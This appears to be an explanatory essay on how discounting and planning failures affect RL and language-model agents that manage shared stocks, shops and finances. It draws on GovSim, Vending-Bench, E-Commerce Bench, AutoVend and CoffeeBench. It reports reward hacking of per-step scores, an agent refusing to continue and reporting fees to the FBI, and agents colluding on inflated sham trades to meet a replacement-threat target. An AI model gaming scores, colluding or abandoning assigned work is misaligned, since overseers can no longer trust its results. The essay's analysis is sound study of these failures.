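A designer who cannot change users' rewards may still control how they receive the resource. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to divide a common pool among people. In each round, participants received resources from the pool and could keep them or return them with interest. If too many people kept their share, less was left to distribute later.

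Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players and used these simulated players to develop the allocation policy before testing it with people. Participants earned a larger surplus under this policy than under two simpler rules, one that gave unconditionally and one that rewarded cooperation. The policy was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to people who did not return resources.

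With these temporary cuts, someone who keeps a share soon receives less, instead of losing out only when the pool runs down. The loss also falls on that person instead of the whole group. The allocator can therefore reduce both the effect of discounting and the incentive to rely on others. Since it also adjusts how much it gives out according to the size of the pool, the overall gain does not show how much the cuts contributed.

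This approach requires an allocator that controls access and can observe who returns what, and a fishing fleet in open water has no such allocator. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a less centralised case, in which each participant is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours.

### Language models sharing a stock

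Researchers have also given shared reserves to language models, which can negotiate in words. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which has three resource-sharing scenarios. Five agents, each running its own copy of the same model, repeatedly decide how much to take. They have to balance their own consumption against preserving the resource.

Only the largest and most powerful models tested ever sustained the resource, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. These models were available by early 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Communication was key to success. It lets agents agree on limits and discuss what others have taken, whereas the agents in the models of Barfuss and colleagues can do neither.

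The failures could also come from poor forecasting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes an added instruction, based on *universalization*, that tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks next month. In the fishery example, five agents could each take 0.0025 per step with half the stock left in the water. The instruction gives them both the result of a calculation and a reason to consider the group, so if survival improves, it would be unclear from that alone whether the agents had been selfish or had miscalculated.

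Later studies add institutions for managing the shared resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study self-governance through executable rules, and other recent studies of language-model groups examine elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. These mechanisms directly address competition, but they can also help an agent that plans badly, because a cap on the harvest works even if the agent doesn't understand the reason for it.

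GovSim's survival rates also don't measure how heavily a model discounts the future. The simulation sets no γ for the models' decisions, and a model may take too much because it expects the others to do so. Giving one model sole control of the same stock would remove that reason. If the model still emptied the stock, the cause could be short-sightedness or arithmetic errors.

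## Language-model agents managing money, stocks and supplies

When a language model runs a simulated shop alone, competition cannot explain a shortage. Discounting is not an obvious explanation either, because developers usually train language models without it.

A language model writes in *tokens* (words or parts of words), and each token usually counts as a step in training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The return stays finite without discounting because answers have a limited length. Often the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer, and at γ = 1 its size does not depend on the answer's length. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that standard training on human preferences had not used discounting either. It suggests that reasoning models may need discounting because they can write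 very long answers even to "What is 2+3=".

The earlier mechanisms therefore apply only partly. Training at γ = 1 gives full weight to a late cost, but only if it arrives before the episode ends. Credit assignment remains hard when thousands of tokens share one final reward, and dense rewards can still favour the wrong behaviour.

### Adding a discount on purpose

A small discount per token can compound into a heavy discount per day. If a model managing the fishery in the example writes 500 tokens per step, a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 per token becomes 0.951 per step, just below the threshold of 0.952 at which taking every fish becomes optimal. If the model writes 250 tokens per step, the factor is 0.975 and the optimal policy leaves about a quarter of the stock.

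Developers who add a discount usually want shorter answers. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with the reward

γᴷ · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, gives the shortest correct answers. A lower γ can sacrifice accuracy. If 400 tokens of reasoning give a 90% chance of a correct answer and 200 tokens give 80%, the shorter reasoning has the higher return when γ is below about 0.9994.

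The experiments support this. On grade-school problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On a harder set, the average length fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. Ayoub and colleagues chose each γ to give the shortest answers that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, so these results are for a well-tuned discount. In a test with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

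*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an effect closer to short-sightedness. Lowering the discount factor γ for the correctness reward made the model switch between approaches more often and quickly give up on any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. But a low γ worked well for a repetition penalty, because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused it. The paper therefore uses a separate γ for each reward.

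A penalty per token can also shorten answers. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty as equivalent to discounting in this setting, while *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty can make a model stop before it has solved the problem. The difference matters most on hard problems, because discounting reduces the reward for a slow success but does not penalize a failed attempt. If a problem takes 800 tokens and the model has a 50% chance of solving it, a penalty of 0.001 per token makes the expected return from trying 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is worse than the 0 from stopping at once. With discounting at γ = 0.999, the expected return from trying is 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.22, which is better than stopping.

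### Rewards for each reasoning step

Some developers use a second network, a *process reward model*, to score every step of a solution. This gives dense feedback, but the model being trained can exploit it if training adds up the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show a response with three steps of thinking about a problem followed by six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. The thinking steps score 2.71 in total and the solution steps −0.17, so the model would have scored higher if it had stopped before attempting a solution.

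Models trained on the sum did learn to think without solving. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues then valued each response by its worst step instead of the sum, which raised the average to 49.3%. Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%.

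Scoring a response by its worst step stops the model from gaining by adding high-scoring steps, but it can still gain by leaving out risky ones. In the example, the worst thinking step scores 0.75 and the worst solution step −0.70, so leaving out the solution raises the score. Trained on process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to send irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. An agent scored on each step of running a shop could similarly score higher by writing plans than by ordering stock.

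### Why behaviour does not reveal a discount factor

Business simulations usually test a trained model by giving it written instructions, such as to maximise its assets on the last day. Under this objective, money earned late counts as much as money earned early. If the model still runs out of money, it may be discounting the future, but several other causes would produce the same result.

In the earlier example of paying 25 to avert a loss of 1,000 due in 500 steps, an agent with γ below 0.993 refuses. A patient agent would also refuse if it thought the loss had less than a 2.5% chance of happening, had forgotten the warning, or had misread the due date. Researchers therefore can't tell from a model's final balance alone whether it undervalues the future, loses track of information or misreads the rules.

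### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models could run a single vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The final score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

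Over five runs each, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, OpenAI's o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Every model's worst run ended below the starting $500, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a run with no sales.

That model's shortest run failed even though the agent still had $476, enough to pay 200 more days of fees, or $400. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and could not stock the machine. It also misread the rule for failure as ten days without sales. It then announced that it had closed the business, reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft and refused to continue.

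Backlund and Petersson found that many collapses began when agents tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a confirmation email, although goods could arrive later that day. Waiting would have solved the problem, but o3-mini stopped using the correct command format and sent about 1,300 messages without a working command.

Misreading the rules is a better explanation than discounting for how these failures began, since trying to stock the machine a few hours early does not give up a later gain for an earlier one. But misreading the rules does not explain why the agents failed to recover. They may have kept building on their own mistaken messages. Researchers could test this by stopping a failing run and giving a fresh copy of the model an accurate summary of its cash, stock and orders. If the copy recovers, the accumulated history was preventing recovery.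 If it repeats the mistake, they could add the exact delivery rule and try again.

Weak evidence suggests that agents did not stop selling simply because they ran out of memory. In most runs, the agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it retrieved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its history reached that limit. Across nine models, the day the history reached the limit had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day sales stopped. But that correlation is based on only nine averages, and a model can lose track of a fact that is still in its history. GPT-4o mini did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000.

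Backlund and Petersson also varied the agent's starting cash and daily fee. With $100 instead of $500, GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items, while $2,500 brought only a slight and uncertain improvement. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often waited for the next day. Making bankruptcy a more distant threat therefore did not improve this model's planning.

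### Cash that arrives late

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. The paper's own benchmark also lasts a year, and an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops. Sales revenue stays in escrow for nine days and then goes to a platform wallet, from which the agent has to withdraw it. The agent goes bankrupt if its bank account is overdrawn on ten mornings in a row.

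Fan and colleagues tested 18 models five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with ¥1.43 million on average, and never went bankrupt. Ten of the 90 runs did, all with four models:

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Average final assets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 | ¥1,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | ¥702,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | ¥258,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | ¥130,000 |

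Eight later models from the same four developers had no bankruptcies in 40 runs, five per model. Five runs are too few to show that any single model is safe, since a model with a 20% risk of bankruptcy per run would still survive all five about a third of the time. Together, though, the 40 runs suggest a real improvement.

Agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. Discounting does not explain those 66 days well, because withdrawing the money would have helped at once. The agents had probably lost track of the wallet or of the need to make withdrawals. Showing both balances every morning would test this. If the overdrafts continued, the next step would be to state the withdrawal rule beside the balances.

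Two of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies came on day 17, so the account must have been overdrawn since day 8. No run had any money in its wallet before day 15. These agents had spent their reserve before they could know how quickly sales would replace it. A long history is an unlikely but not impossible cause so early in the year, because GPT-5.5 took in about 2,759 tokens per turn and the software began deleting old messages at 120,000 tokens. Misjudging the delay and undervaluing the risk both remain plausible causes. To distinguish them, an experimenter could give the agent a day-by-day cash forecast before each purchase. An agent that had misjudged the delay should then buy less, while one that undervalued the risk might not.

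Models with larger cash reserves did not always rank higher. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run and finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. A penalty on low cash could therefore have lowered their scores, although the comparison does not show that small reserves caused their success.

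Survival was much rarer in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which simulates managing a company's finances for 132 months. Only 16% of runs lasted the full period. The agent has a limited budget of tools for checking cash, records and market conditions, so a company can fail because the agent did not check its position in time. Repeating the runs with the cash position and forecast shown without using the tool budget would distinguish these failures from those caused by agents taking risks with the reserve.

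### Stock in the wrong place

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger vending business. One agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The table gives averages over three runs per model. The last row shows a fixed rule that estimates demand from recent sales and restocks weekly.

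| Agent | Final assets, thousand yuan | Average share of shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |

All 15 model runs ended with more than the starting money, so the collapses seen in early Vending-Bench runs did not recur. The models have improved since then, but AutoVend also removes one source of error. Its daily report lists arrivals and delayed orders, so an agent does not have to infer from an email whether its goods have come.

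Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty on 25% of machine-days, while it held suitable products in the warehouse. It missed sales as a result, though its low waste and high profit per yuan of stock could make it look careful. It may have overlooked the empty machines or put too much weight on the visit fee. A list of empty machines with the expected profit from each visit would help show which.

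In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product on day 169, when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in stock and had recorded no sales of the product since day 136. The score counts unexpired stock at its full cost, and warehouse rent is 0.03 yuan per unit per day, so the extra units would lower the final score by only about 20 yuan. Most of the loss would come after the run ended, when the units expired unsold. The order may therefore reflect the scoring rule rather than neglect of the future. However, Kimi K3 had repeated the same bundle of 21 products six times, so habit or a failure to check the warehouse is a more likely cause than deliberate use of the rule. Valuing unsold stock at what customers would pay for it, and telling the agent so, would test this. If the agent still ordered the bundle, the scoring rule would not be the reason.

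GLM-5.3-Flash once requested four units each for several machines when only three were left. It corrected the order, but made the same impossible requests five days later. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model could fix an error without changing its later plans. The agent had a notebook, so this could be tested usefully by writing the correction there and checking whether the error returned. If it did, the agent was either not reading its notes or not applying them.

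### Scores that leave later costs out

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), language models run six firms that grow, roast and sell coffee for 90 days. Each firm starts with $7,000 and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Unsold beans expire. The tested model runs one roaster and has to maximise net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, while Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577. A fixed rule earned $3,163, which was more than three of the eight models did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most here but did much worse than the fixed rule in AutoVend, so skill with one kind of reserve may not carry over to another.

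A roaster that did nothing in this test lost $2,806 in 90 days, well under half of its starting cash, so an agent could avoid bankruptcy without planning. The differences in income came largely from the prices at which the models bought and sold.

Sugiura and colleagues also ran 30-day versions in which the prompt told both roasters that they would be replaced if they missed a revenue target, and that profit and costs did not matter. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Payment was due in 90 days, so the revenue counted immediately but the bills came due after the run ended. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such a deal under the same target.

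A profit target led to hoarding. Two GPT-6 Astra agents acting as coffee roasters sold each other 1 kg of beans for $12,000, and each kept its purchase on the books at that price. One then turned down real orders because roasting would have used up the overvalued beans. Writing leftover stock down to its market value at the end reduced such inflated trades from all three runs to one of three. These agents followed a score that left out later costs or overvalued a reserve, as changing the valuation rule showed directly. Short-sightedness does not explain their behavior, because they planned well ahead.

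### Energy budgets and set points

Some tests replace money with energy. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) places models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a grid world with food that regrows. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions do not include survival as a goal, so an agent's starvation would not show that it discounts the future. Adding an instruction to live as long as possible would test whether the agent can manage its energy when survival is the goal.

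In a 2025 study, Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple text tasks on sustainable harvesting and on homeostasis, or keeping quantities near their targets. The models often managed well at first, but in some runs they later began to accumulate one quantity without limit and rarely recovered. Undervaluing the future would not by itself make an agent gather more than it needs. The late start suggests that the growing history of the run caused the change. The researchers could test this by giving the current levels and targets to a fresh copy of the model without that history and checking whether it returned to the target.

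### An experiment with the fishery

A single task based on the fishery example could distinguish between the three explanations. The experimenter would give a model sole control of a full stock, state the growth formula and ask for the largest total catch over 1,000 steps. Taking everything at once yields a total catch of 1, while holding the stock at half its full size until the last step yields about 13.5.

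One group of agents would see its whole history. A second would start afresh at every step, with only the rules and the current stock. A third would also start afresh, but with a calculator showing the future stock and total catch for any plan. If only the first group overfished, the cause would be the long history. If the first two groups overfished but the third did not, the cause would be difficulty understanding or applying the growth rule.

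If the third group still took too many fish, its agents might well be undervaluing the future, and varying the growth rate would test this further. An agent with γ = 0.95 should empty the fishery when a small stock grows by less than about 5.3% per step and leave some fish when it grows faster. The same model should also show a similar γ when deciding whether to pay for a repair that prevents a later breakdown. If the two values differed widely, no single discount factor would describe its behaviour.
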